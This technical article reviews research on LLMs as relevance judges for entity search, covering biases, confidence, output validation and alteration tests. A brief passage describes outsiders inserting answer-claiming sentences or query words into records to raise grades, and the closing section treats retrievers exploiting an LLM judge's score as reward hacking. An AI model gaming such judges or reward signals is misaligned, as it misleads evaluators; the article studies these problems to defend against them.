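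Entities make this problem harder because a matching name is often good evidence of relevance. A user who searches for "brooklyn bridge" probably wants the entity called Brooklyn Bridge. But an American television series has the same name, so its record also begins with the full query, much like the passages that Gemma misjudged. The series is clearly irrelevant to the query "brooklyn bridge height".

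A test set should include irrelevant entities that share a name with the right answer, such as a footballer called Michael Müller for a query about Berlin's politicians. If the judge grades these as relevant much more often than other irrelevant entities, it relies too heavily on names. A second test is to add the query to the description of an entity graded 0 and judge it again. The grade should stay at 0.

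That second test also matters for security if outsiders can edit the records, as sellers can in many product catalogues. Alaofi and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. For most of the large models, this was less effective than inserting the query's own words, so a filter that checks only for suspicious instructions would miss the more effective trick.

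### Long and short records

Longer records can also raise grades, as the abstracts seem to have done on DBpedia-Entity v2. To test this, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages and check that the meaning stayed the same. The four judges consistently gave lower grades to the shortened versions. Switching between active and passive voice had no comparable effect.

The result for longer passages is less convincing. Expanding the passages raised initially low grades but could lower high ones. Because the researchers chose the passages by the judge's first grade, an inconsistent judge would show a similar pattern even if length had no effect, since regrading can only raise a 0 or lower a 3.

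Length can also cause the opposite error when a long text contains only one important fact. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to mark the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, and the models struggled when only a small passage in a long article was relevant. A model could just as easily miss an end date in an entity with 200 other fields.

Adding true facts that are irrelevant to the query, such as awards or a list of identifiers, to a record tests for both errors. For the mayor query, Müller's grade should stay at 0 and Wegner's at 2. If Müller's grade rises, the judge gives longer records higher grades, and if Wegner's falls, it misses relevant facts in long records. Correlating record length with grade is a poor substitute for this test, because important entities tend to have longer records and may actually be relevant more often.

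### The order of two entities

In pairwise judging, the model's choice can depend on which item comes first. Yu and colleagues showed models each pair of passages in both orders and didn't allow ties. One passage in each pair had a higher human grade. The models contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of the pairs. The lowest figure, for Llama on the 2020 passages, may be about 30%, because the reported shares of correct, wrong and contradictory verdicts add up to only 94%.

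A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on 50% of pairs. But when the models gave the same verdict in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. On a contradictory pair, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, so asking only once, in a random order, would give the right answer on about 72% to 77% of all pairs. Asking twice identifies the more reliable verdicts, but it takes twice as many model calls and leaves many pairs undecided.

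The swap test is especially useful on pairs of entities that share a name. It should also include pairs that people find easy, because the small models didn't contradict themselves only when the choice was close. They did so on nearly a third of the pairs that compared one of the best passages with an irrelevant one.

Judging one entity at a time removes this error, but the prompt still lists the grades in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested the order of the entries in a scoring rubric. Even the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, picked a different best answer for 21% to 38% of the prompts when the order changed. To check an entity prompt, a team can list the grades from 0 to 2 instead of 2 to 0, count how many labels change, and compare that with how many change when it runs the same prompt twice.

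### The entities judged just before

If a prompt contains several items, the first ones can shift the standard the model applies to the rest. Search researchers call this effect threshold priming, and it also occurs in people who judge relevance. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tested it on ten TREC 2019 queries by placing passages with a human grade of 2 after either highly relevant passages (grade 3) or irrelevant ones (grade 0).

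The table shows the average grade, over the ten queries, that the same four passages received when they came after four others. The paper calls the third model both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Judge | After highly relevant passages | After irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 |

GPT-4 shifted by more than half a grade, but the direction isn't always the same. In batches of eight and eight, Llama 2 70B gave slightly higher grades after highly relevant passages.

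Search results create similar conditions because they are usually ranked from best to worst. For "Professional sports teams in Philadelphia", a batch in that order would begin with several correct teams, and the helpful but incomplete answers further down might then get a 0 instead of a 1. Nobody seems to have published this experiment with entities, but Xie and Alanwar's work on batches suggests that the problem isn't limited to passages or to models as old as these.

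A team can run the same experiment with about 30 entities that people graded 1, placing each once after four entities graded 2 and once after four graded 0. If the model's average grades differ between the two positions, shuffling the batches will spread the error more evenly across systems, but only judging entities one at a time will remove it.

Giving the judge a personality is a less dependable fix. In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) told models to act as people with certain traits. A highly agreeable persona reduced threshold priming in all eight set-ups with two Llama 3 models and in none with GPT-3.5. The study didn't measure whether the labels became more accurate.

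### Well-known entities

A judge might also overrate the relevance of famous entities because they appear more often in its training data. No published study appears to test this for relevance labels on entities. The closest evidence comes from questions with factual answers.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare Wikidata entities, for example to say which of two rivers is longer. Famous rivers are often longer, so the researchers balanced the questions to make the more famous entity the right answer in exactly half of them, independently of its position in the prompt and of whether the model knew the figures.

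The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct answer was the more famous entity as when it was the less famous one. For example, a model that was right 60% of the time when the less famous entity was correct would be right 66% to 75% of the time when the more famous one was. The effect was consistent across model sizes but smaller than the effect of order. The models used the figures more when allowed to reason first.

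*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar preference for famous options in 22 LLMs answering multiple-choice questions. For example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. These models had to rely partly on memory, whereas a judge with an entity's complete record can look up the answer. An entity's fame is therefore most likely to affect its label when the record lacks the fact needed to judge its relevance.

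Fame is hard to separate from record length. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures an entity's fame by its number of Wikidata statements, so a judge that prefers long records would appear to prefer famous entities. 62% of entities have fewer than 20 statements, and only 5% have 50 or more.

A fair test for popularity bias compares entities with the same human grade and records of similar length, but very different numbers of page views. Among entities graded 0, the judge should accept famous and obscure ones equally often. If it doesn't, the team can replace the names with neutral ones and judge the records again. Replacing names works for list queries such as the one about Philadelphia's teams, but not for queries that name the entity. In a product catalogue, the team can change only the signs of popularity in a record, such as the number of reviews. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search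 Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses this design for academic papers, varying only the information about their standing.

### Why the judge's confidence is a poor warning

Checking only the labels a judge is least confident about may miss many of its errors, because models can be about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to the grade it chose. On the 2019 passages, Qwen's average was 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it was wrong. Gemma was slightly more confident in its false positives than in its correct "relevant" labels. Llama had the largest gap, averaging 0.908 for correct "relevant" labels and 0.870 for false positives on the 2020 passages.

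These figures are flawed because they measure the model's confidence in an exact grade but count the label as correct if it falls on the right side of the binary cutoff. If the model divides its confidence between a 2 and a 3, it appears unsure even though either grade would count as relevant. Asking for a binary label avoids this problem, and the models' confidence was still above 95% for both correct and incorrect binary labels. In pairwise judging, confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of the pairs where the model's two answers conflicted.

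Another way to look for errors is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each relevance grade. Assigning the models a personality changed both the grades and the stated confidence. A confidence of 90 therefore depends on both the prompt and the item, and can't be read as a 90% chance of being right.

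Stated confidence still contained some information. The researchers trained a classifier on the grades and confidence scores from eleven prompts, using 10% of the TREC 2021 labels, and its predictions were worse without the confidence scores. But the method required human labels and eleven judgments per passage, and the result doesn't show that a single confidence score can identify wrong labels.

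A model's token probabilities can also be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Token probabilities are not always available. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) left calibration out of their study of 21 judges because most of the providers didn't offer them.

Averages can hide a small group of low-confidence labels that are mostly wrong, so the judge's confidence is worth testing as a warning of errors before a team gives up on it. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of 500 human-labelled pairs. If it is also wrong on about 20% of the 50 pairs with the lowest confidence, having people review those 50 catches about 10 errors, the same as reviewing a random 50. If it is wrong on half of them, the review catches about 25. Contradictory judgments when the same two items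 are shown in both orders may be a better warning than low confidence, at least in pairwise judging.

### Whether stronger models remove these errors

Newer models still grade more generously than people in some studies. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026), GPT-5.1 graded TREC 2019 passages from 0 to 3. Its grades averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, compared with a human average of 0.79.

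Benescu and de Jong argue that many of the human grades are wrong. Of the passages that people had graded 0, GPT-5.1 with reasoning gave 94 a grade of 3, and the researchers judged the human grade to be wrong in 89 of these cases. Some of these judgments are convincing. For example, one passage answers a query about the difference between two McDonald's burgers by stating that the McDouble has one slice of cheese instead of two.

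But the researchers knew both grades when they decided, and some of their decisions are doubtful. For the query "example of monotonic function", they side with GPT-5.1's grade of 3 for a passage about a percentage that rose "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next. A mathematics student would hardly call that a perfect answer. The researchers also checked only the most extreme disagreements, not the much larger group that people graded 0 and the model graded 1, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap is real overrating.

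The errors they do admit look like ones an entity judge could make. For "lps laws definition", GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to two passages about lipopolysaccharides, bacterial molecules that are also abbreviated LPS. For a question about Paris's CDG airport, it gave a 3 to a list of things that "CDG" can stand for. Both errors involve a shared name, and the model made them even though it reasoned before answering.

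Stronger models can also be too strict. On the Wikipedia articles, Saha and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B accepted far too many, while newer GPT mini models were too strict. This test is the closest of these to entity search, since a Wikipedia article usually covers one entity. The prompt included a full description of what the searcher wanted, and such descriptions also made judges stricter in other studies. Lowering every grade to correct for overrating could therefore make a strict judge less accurate.

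Larger models do not always agree better with human assessors. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) compared three sizes of Rank1, a model built to rank search results. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human assessors better than the 14-billion and 32-billion versions in 60% of cases.

The evidence on order effects covers more recent models, but the tasks are less like judging relevance. Norman and colleagues had 21 LLM judges choose between two chatbot answers, with reasoning switched off in models that had it. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. A score of 0 means no overall preference for either position.

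| Judge | Order bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.192 |

In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, Qwen had the worst order bias but was also among the most consistent when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992. Repeating a prompt unchanged can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Length mattered very little, with a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict, but Norman and colleagues warn that they tested only one prompt and one way of measuring length.

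Low order bias on one task doesn't guarantee low order bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small order bias on chatbot answers. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare pairs of summaries in both orders, its choice depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of these it picked whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it pick whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent cases and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

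Testing a judge for order effects with two copies of the same record can miss the problem. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges shown two identical answers called a tie every time, whatever the order. Order effects appeared only when one of the two answers displayed citations. Test pairs should therefore differ in the ways that real candidates do, for example with one full record and one sparse one.

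## Checking single scores against the record

A judge may give Michael Müller a 0 for the mayor query because his record shows that his term ended in 2021. The same 0 could also result if the prompt contained someone else's record, if the model relied on its training data instead of the record, or if a program turned an unreadable answer into a zero. A score is unverified unless there is evidence that the judge had the right record, used it and returned a valid answer. The judge's confidence is a poor substitute for this evidence, since models are often about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

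The checks below are ordered by how much compute they need, from those that code can apply to every score to those that need further calls to the model. They apply once code has matched the record's identifier to the query-entity pair.

### Validating the output

A program that reads the judge's answer may find no grade, two different grades, a grade of 1.5, a refusal or a sentence that breaks off. Programmers often assign a default grade then, and 0 is tempting because it already means "not relevant". Suppose the answer for Kai Wegner breaks off and the program records a 0. In the earlier example, the nDCG of system B, which ranked the three entities perfectly, would fall from 1 to 0.63 and that of system A from 0.67 to 0.50, cutting B's lead from 0.33 to 0.13.

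In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested how well 37 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and early 2025, keep to a requested format. The task was to decide whether a chatbot's answer could harm a brand, and the format test used 15 items.

| Requested format | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation first, verdict at the end | Inconsistent |
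| Verdict in double brackets, anywhere in the text | Reliable for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON object, other text allowed around it | Reliable for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON object and nothing else | Only a few models were consistent |

They kept the models that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of their answers, which left 30. They made an exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which sometimes left out a closing bracket, and wrote a more tolerant program to read its answers. With only 15 items, the 90% rule allows one failure. A model that gives invalid JSON in one answer out of ten would pass about 55% of the time, so a team needs a few hundred answers to measure its own model's failure rate.

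In the later tests on full datasets, most of the 12 remaining models formatted about 99% of their answers correctly, but with the longest prompt and the most complex items, models of up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74% to 85% correctly. Some models refused to judge harmful content. Others answered "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar". An entity judge would probably give the most invalid answers on long records, sensitive subjects such as drugs, and borderline entities. Dropping those answers would therefore remove more of these entities than others from the evaluation.

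Many providers can now force a model's output to fit a fixed schema, which prevents missing brackets and invented grades, but the model can still give an evasive answer in a free-text field. When Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to copy out the relevant parts of 4,858 Wikipedia articles that people had marked relevant, it replied with phrases such as "No relevant information" for up to 340 of them. With one set of examples, Llama 3.1 8B finished its answer and then invented a further example in about 14% to 16% of cases. A program that reads the last grade in the output would pick up the grade for the invented item.

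The program should accept an answer only if it contains exactly one grade from the allowed set. It should store anything else as "invalid", try again once or twice, and pass the pair to a person if the retries fail. The team should report the number of invalid answers for each search system. If 3% of one system's results lack a valid grade but only 0.2% of another's do, the comparison between them is suspect.

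### Asking for the deciding field

The judge can return the field that decided the grade and copy its value:

```
{"grade": 0,
 "field": "positions_held[0].end_date",
 "value": "2021-12-21"}
```

Code then looks up that field in the stored record and compares the values. If the field doesn't exist or the value differs, either the judge made it up or the prompt contained the wrong record.

A field name is easier to check than a quotation. Saha and colleagues wanted passages copied word for word, but 30% of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs for one collection contained at least ten characters that didn't appear in the article, and 11% contained at least a hundred. An exact text match would reject many of these outputs, even where the model had paraphrased only slightly.

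The judge also needs a way to report that the record doesn't contain the answer. *Beyond Questions*, which measures what LLMs know about 10,000 entities, has a useful model for this. Its judge receives one triple and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the triple, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. If the evidence conflicts, the judge must choose the last option. An adapted version for the mayor query could look like this:

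```
Statement: Michael Müller is Governing Mayor of Berlin
on 5 December 2026.
```

```
Using only the entity record, choose one answer.
a = The record shows that the statement is true.
b = The record shows that the statement is false.
c = This cannot be determined from the record, or the
    record contradicts itself.
Return JSON with "answer", "field" and "value".
```

The answer is b with Müller's full record and c if the end date is unknown. Under the sample prompt in the section on wording, the judge gives the lower grade when a fact is missing, which makes an incomplete record look like an irrelevant entity. With a separate answer for missing facts, the team can find and complete those records.

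The judge in *Beyond Questions*, Gemma 4 26B, agreed with people on 83% of 200 triples, so its true agreement rate is probably between 77% and 88%. It could be too literal. "Ramal" is Portuguese for "branch line", but the judge left undetermined whether the Ramal de Braga, a Portuguese railway, was one, because none of the triples it received said so outright. A high share of c answers may therefore come from an overly strict judge rather than incomplete records. Reading a few dozen of those answers should settle which.

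### Whether correct labels rest on the right evidence

A judge can cite a real field and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it might give Müller a 2 and cite the office of Governing Mayor. The field exists and the value matches, but the judge has ignored the end date.

Saha and colleagues tested whether models find the same evidence as people. They used two Wikipedia collections from 2009 and 2010 in which human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each article. The models received six worked examples and then had to extract the relevant text. The table shows the results, averaged over articles, for the set of examples that gave the highest recall.

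| Model and collection | Share of the model's text that people had highlighted | Share of the human highlights that the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2009 | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 2009 | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2010 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 2010 | 53% | 84% |

Llama found much of the evidence by selecting a lot of text. It extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases on the 2009 collection and 70% on the 2010 one. Both models did worse when the evidence was scattered. On the 2009 collection, averaged over queries, 62% of the text GPT-4.1-mini extracted matched the human highlights when the highlights formed a single passage, compared with 50% when they formed several passages.

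The experiment doesn't quite show whether LLMs are "right for the right reason", the question in the paper's title. The models labelled articles for relevance in one test and extracted evidence in another. The second test covered all the relevant articles, including those the same model had rejected in the first. GPT-4.1-mini had accepted only 61% of the relevant articles from 2009. The figures therefore measure how well a model finds evidence when the prompt implies there is some, not how often a correct label had a sound basis. People may also disagree about where a relevant passage begins and ends, and the collections contain little information on how much they disagree.

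Entity records allow a more direct test. People can mark the field or fields that decide the grade for a few hundred pairs, and the judge can return its grade and the field it relied on in the same answer. The team can then count the correct grades for which the judge named a field that people also marked. A judge with 90% correct grades but only 60% correct fields may be relying on names or memory, and could be less accurate on less familiar entities.

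Having the model review its own verdict is a poor alternative. When Biskupski and Kleber showed six models their own verdicts and explanations and asked them to correct any mistakes, nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse. A team that wants a second opinion should use a different model and hide the first verdict from it.

### Running the checkable conditions in code

Many queries contain a condition that code can check without a model. *STARK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a search benchmark built around such queries. One example query is for a Radio Flyer tricycle that is fun and safe for a child.

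An example query is "tricycles from Radio Flyer that are fun and safe". The brand is a field, so code can compare it. The judge has to decide from the description and reviews whether a tricycle is fun and safe. The four tricycles below are invented.

| Tricycle | Brand, checked by code | Fun and safe, checked by the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Radio Flyer | Yes, citing two reviews | Relevant |
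| B | Another brand | Not asked | Not relevant |
| C | Radio Flyer | Cannot be determined, no reviews | A person decides |
| D | Field is empty | Yes, citing the description | A person looks up the brand |

Code should treat D's empty field as unknown, not as a different brand. It should also compare brand identifiers where they exist, because "Radio Flyer" and "Radio Flyer Inc." are different strings.

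Checking the brand first saves a call to the model for B. It is also worth having the judge grade the whole query for a sample of products like B. If the judge rates B relevant, the team has found an error without paying for a human label.

Each query has to be split into conditions. An LLM can do this, but a mistake would affect every entity judged for that query, so a person should check the result. This takes one check per query instead of one per query-entity pair.

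### How STARK builds its correct answers

Wu and colleagues used the same split to produce answers for about 33,600 queries on three knowledge bases, which cover Amazon products, academic papers and biomedicine. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They filled in a template such as "products made by [brand]" and retrieved every entity that met this condition.
2. They picked one of these entities at random, called the gold answer, and had an LLM extract properties from its text, such as what reviewers liked about it.
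3. Two LLMs wrote and rephrased a query that combined the condition with the properties.
4. Several LLMs checked the entities from the first step against the properties. An entity counted as correct only if every model accepted it.

In the last step, the model is prompted to name the source that supports each property of a product, such as "features-#3" or "reviews-#2", or to answer "NA" if nothing does. This is close to the field check above, but "NA" doesn't distinguish a product whose reviewers call it unsafe from one with no reviews. For academic papers, the model is prompted to answer only true or false.

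To validate the filter, Wu and colleagues counted how often it accepted the gold answer, which should always pass because the properties came from its own text. The filter accepted it for 86.6% of the product queries, 98.9% of the paper queries and 92.3% of the biomedical ones. Like the clicks in LaQuE, this test measures only sensitivity and doesn't show how many wrong entities the filter accepted, although the paper presents it as a test of precision.

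The filter's sensitivity is probably lower than 86.6% for the other correct products, because their text matches the properties less closely than the gold answer's does. Even at 86.6%, a query with 20 correct products would lose two or three, and a search system that found those would get no credit for them.

In the human validation, 63 participants rated a sample of the queries but did not check these labels. On average, 94.1% gave a neutral or better rating for naturalness, 85.3% for diversity and 89.4% for practicality. People did check the answers to a separate set of 263 queries that other participants had written, so a team that needs dependable labels should give more weight to results on that smaller set.

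A condition that code can run may also differ from what the searcher asked for. One STARK query is for diving weights that would "fit well" with a particular waterproof bag. The product knowledge base has no field for compatibility. Its only links between products record that customers bought or viewed them together, and the LLM that wrote the queries was prompted to describe linked products as matching or working together. Code can confirm that customers bought both items, but not that one fits the other.

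### Altering the record and judging it again

The remaining check changes the record and observes whether the grade changes as it should. For the mayor query, the expected results are:

| Change to the record | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|
| Put Müller's facts under Wegner's name | 2 | 0 |
| Delete Müller's end date | 0 | Cannot be determined |
| Delete Wegner's position as mayor | 2 | Cannot be determined |
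| Delete Wegner's year of birth | 2 | 2 |
| Reorder the fields of either record | 2 or 0 | Unchanged |

If Wegner still scores 2 when his facts are replaced with Müller's, the judge is relying on his name or on what the model learned in training, much as the models in Canedo's experiments did when given unrelated facts. If Müller still scores 0 when his record has no end date, the judge may be using knowledge from training that he left office. It is easier to tell whether the judge uses the record when the entities are little known, because the model has learned less about them.

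Someone has to check that each alteration really does what it should. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, use an LLM agent to write such tests for any judge, and check three things:

- whether the planned change and its expected effect suit what the judge measures
- whether the altered text contains the planned change
- whether the expected effect applies to this particular item

Deleting an end date works for the mayor query but not for a search for "Michael Müller politician", where the grade should stay the same. It also fails if the description still calls him a "former mayor". *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of answers based on retrieved text, deals with this by changing one decisive value everywhere it appears and removing other clues to the original value.

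Performance on alteration tests can track accuracy. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how well they passed tests of whether a text is faithful to its source, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was only 0.10 for tests from the *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which uses a fixed list of changes, such as reversing the meaning or altering the layout. These results don't involve relevance, but they suggest that tests should fit the task, which for entities means deleting the field that decides the grade rather than a random one.

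Weak judges can do badly on such tests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B judged 493 pairs of chatbot replies, with one reply in each pair written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. It judged both replies correctly in 38% of the pairs, judged both incorrectly in 18%, and gave both the same verdict in the other 44%. Random guessing would average 25%, 25% and 50%.

The closest evidence on entities comes from a study of entity alignment by Ravideshik and Kejriwal. They had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 score pairs of records that describe the same thing, then altered the records and counted how often a change lowered the score by more than 2 points out of 10. On biomedical records, hiding the names lowered the score by that much for 61% to 69% of pairs in six of the nine combinations of model and prompt, and for 18% to 48% in the other three. Removing 30%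 or 50% of the evidence did so for at most 7%. Changing the order had little effect on any dataset.

The judges evidently relied heavily on the names of biomedical entities. In alignment, a shared name is good evidence, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. Half the evidence may also still have been enough to recognise a match. The test used only matching pairs, so it can't show whether a misleading name would make a judge accept a wrong pair. Swapping names between relevant and irrelevant entities tests this directly.

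Grade changes after reordering matter only if they happen more often than when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. To check an important single score, the team can delete the field that the judge cited and run the prompt again. If the grade stays the same, either another field supports it, which a person can quickly confirm, or the cited field wasn't its real basis.

### Errors in the knowledge base itself

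A score can pass every check and still be wrong, because the judge and the code read the same record. Wegner's record may show no end date for days or weeks after his successor takes office. Until it is updated, the judge will give him a 2 and cite a real field, the code will report that his term hasn't ended, and the alteration tests will show that the judge uses the record correctly.

*Beyond Questions* gives a rough idea of how many entities can go out of date like this. In a sample of 100 Wikipedia entities, 25, including young public figures, had facts likely to change in the short or medium term. Another 29 had facts that were unlikely to change, and 46 had facts that would never change, such as those about historical events. A company's product catalogue probably changes faster, since prices and stock levels can change daily.

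Recording when someone last confirmed each field helps to find outdated facts, but not facts that were wrong from the start. To find those, a person has to sample some scores and check the fact that decided each one against an independent source. For Wegner, that source could be the city government's website. For a tricycle, it could be the manufacturer's safety information, since a customer's review doesn't prove that the tricycle is safe, even if the record copies it accurately.

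## What unchecked labels do to training and to system comparisons

Checking LLM labels one by one is slow, so most are used unchecked. The same errors in them can spoil a training set but barely affect a comparison of search systems.

### Why labels get worse when answers are rare

Qwen had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 72.5% on DBpedia-Entity v2 when given titles and abstracts, based on the counts rebuilt earlier. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates, first with about the same share of relevant entities as in that collection and then with 5% relevant.

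| | 340 relevant | 50 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, and the judge accepts it | 262 | 39 |
| Irrelevant, but the judge accepts it | 182 | 261 |
| "Relevant" labels that are right | 59% | 13% |
| "Irrelevant" labels that are right | 86% | 98% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. But when only 50 entities are relevant, it can wrongly accept any of the other 950, and its false positives outnumber its correct finds by almost seven to one. It would need a specificity of about 97% to bring precision back to 59%.

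The same thing happens with real data. In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label passages from a TREC collection for conversational search. Its binary kappa was 0.54 on a sample with about equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages, but 0.27 on the full pool, where only about 11% were relevant. The counts for the balanced sample give a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 71%, and with those rates the kappa on the full pool should be 0.28, very close to the observed value. GPT-3.5's error rates were about the same on both sets, but about 26% of its "relevant" labels would be right on the full pool, compared with 75% on the sample.

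For entities, the share of "relevant" labels that are right could be as low as 13% but is probably higher, because a list with few relevant entities usually contains many irrelevant ones that are easy to reject. If 97 of the 950 irrelevant candidates are as hard to reject as those in DBpedia-Entity v2, and the judge wrongly accepts only 1% of the other 853, about half of its "relevant" labels would be right. A team can estimate the share for its own data by having people check a hundred of the judge's "relevant" labels, drawn at random from the set it plans to use.

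### What a wrong label teaches a ranking model

Many search systems turn the query and every item into vectors (lists of numbers) and return the items whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Training moves the query closer to items labelled relevant and further from those labelled irrelevant. A false positive for Michael Müller therefore moves his vector closer to the mayor query, and probably those of other former office-holders with similar records. If Kai Wegner, the right answer, is wrongly labelled irrelevant, training moves his vector further away.

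False negatives are common even without an LLM, because most training sets have labels for only a few items per query. Developers usually treat the rest as irrelevant and train on the "hard negatives", the unlabelled items that most resemble the query. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, point out that this means choosing items for their difficulty without checking whether they contain the answer. Harder negatives are more likely to be answers that nobody labelled.

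LLM labels can repair some of this damage. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with a collection of 1.6 million query-passage pairs from 15 datasets. Removing eight of the datasets shrank the collection by more than half but raised nDCG over the first ten results by 1.0 point out of 100 on BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks. The researchers then had LLMs re-examine the hard negatives and relabel those that were relevant. Two retrieval models trained on the corrected data made modest gains from the label changes alone, of 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and 1.7 to 1.8 on another benchmark, AIR-Bench.

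Choi and colleagues label passages relevant or irrelevant, or remove them from the training set. An LLM first copies an answer from each passage or reports that there is none. It then ranks the copied answers, including the one from the passage originally labelled relevant. A negative whose answer ranks above the original's becomes a positive. One whose answer ranks lower is removed, and one without an answer stays a negative. Combining promotion and removal worked better than either step alone.

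When a weak judge flags hard negatives as relevant, removing them from the training data is much safer than promoting them to positives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hard negatives are actually relevant. A judge with Qwen's error rates would flag 77 of them, along with about 248 irrelevant ones. If a team promoted everything flagged, only 24% of the new positives would be correct. If it removed them instead, the share of false negatives in the remaining set would fall from 10% to 3%, but the team would also lose the 248 or so good negatives.

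The method of Choi and colleagues would also need changes to suit entities. Their prompt requires any answer that differs in meaning from the original positive's to rank below it. If an old label marks Müller as the answer to the mayor query, Wegner's record would drop out of the training data because it gives a different answer, and Müller would remain the positive. Similarly, for the list query "Professional sports teams in Philadelphia", the model might treat each additional team as a different answer and remove it.

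### LLM labels compared with clicks

Clicks are the usual cheap alternative for training. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, a November 2025 study, trained the same kind of ranking model separately on clicks and on labels from Qwen2.5 32B. It used logs from the Chinese search engines Sogou and Baidu, with about 260,000 queries from each. The table shows nDCG over the first ten results, measured against human grades.

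| Queries | Sogou, clicks | Sogou, LLM labels | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.606 | 0.631 |
| Frequent | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Medium | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The model trained on LLM labels did better overall, but the one trained on clicks did slightly better on frequent queries. The gap on frequent queries was large only for the first result on Sogou, where the click-trained model scored 0.923 and the LLM-trained model 0.833. According to the researchers, clicks work better on frequent queries because these already return mostly relevant pages, so the best order depends on authority and quality, which clicks reflect but the LLM had little information about. When they added ten clearly irrelevant documents to each test list, the click-trained model lost far more accuracy than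 the LLM-trained one.

On Sogou, training on the LLM labels beat training on clicks only when Qwen saw the whole result list at once. When Qwen graded each page separately, the trained model scored 0.864, slightly below the one trained on clicks, and the labelling cost $333 instead of $49. The advice to judge entities one at a time was for test collections. Training a ranking model mainly requires labels that show which items in a list are better than others, and an LLM can judge that more easily when it sees the items together.

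The study also combined clicks with LLM labels. The better of its two methods gave clicks more weight on frequent queries and LLM labels more weight on the rest, and it improved results at every frequency. The same weighting probably makes sense for entities. LLM labels should help more in an industrial parts catalogue, where most queries are rare, than on a site where millions of people look up celebrities and popular queries get plenty of clicks.

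Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues against using LLM labels for evaluation but accepts that they may be useful as noisy training data.

### When the judge's score becomes the target

A team can also use the judge's score as a reward. The retriever returns some entities, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. This is riskier than training on a fixed set of labels, which contains a limited number of errors. The retriever keeps producing new results, and whenever it finds a kind of entity that the judge overrates, training makes it return more of that kind. For example, if the judge overrates records that repeat the query's words, the retriever will learn to favour those records.

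In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compare the bias of LLM judges with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system scores highly without doing the task. They are particularly concerned about retrievers trained on LLM labels, because an LLM judge may then accept errors that the retriever learned from its labels. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) expect LLM and human labels to agree less as developers build such judges into their systems. Both papers argue from general principles, and neither trains a retriever on LLM labels.

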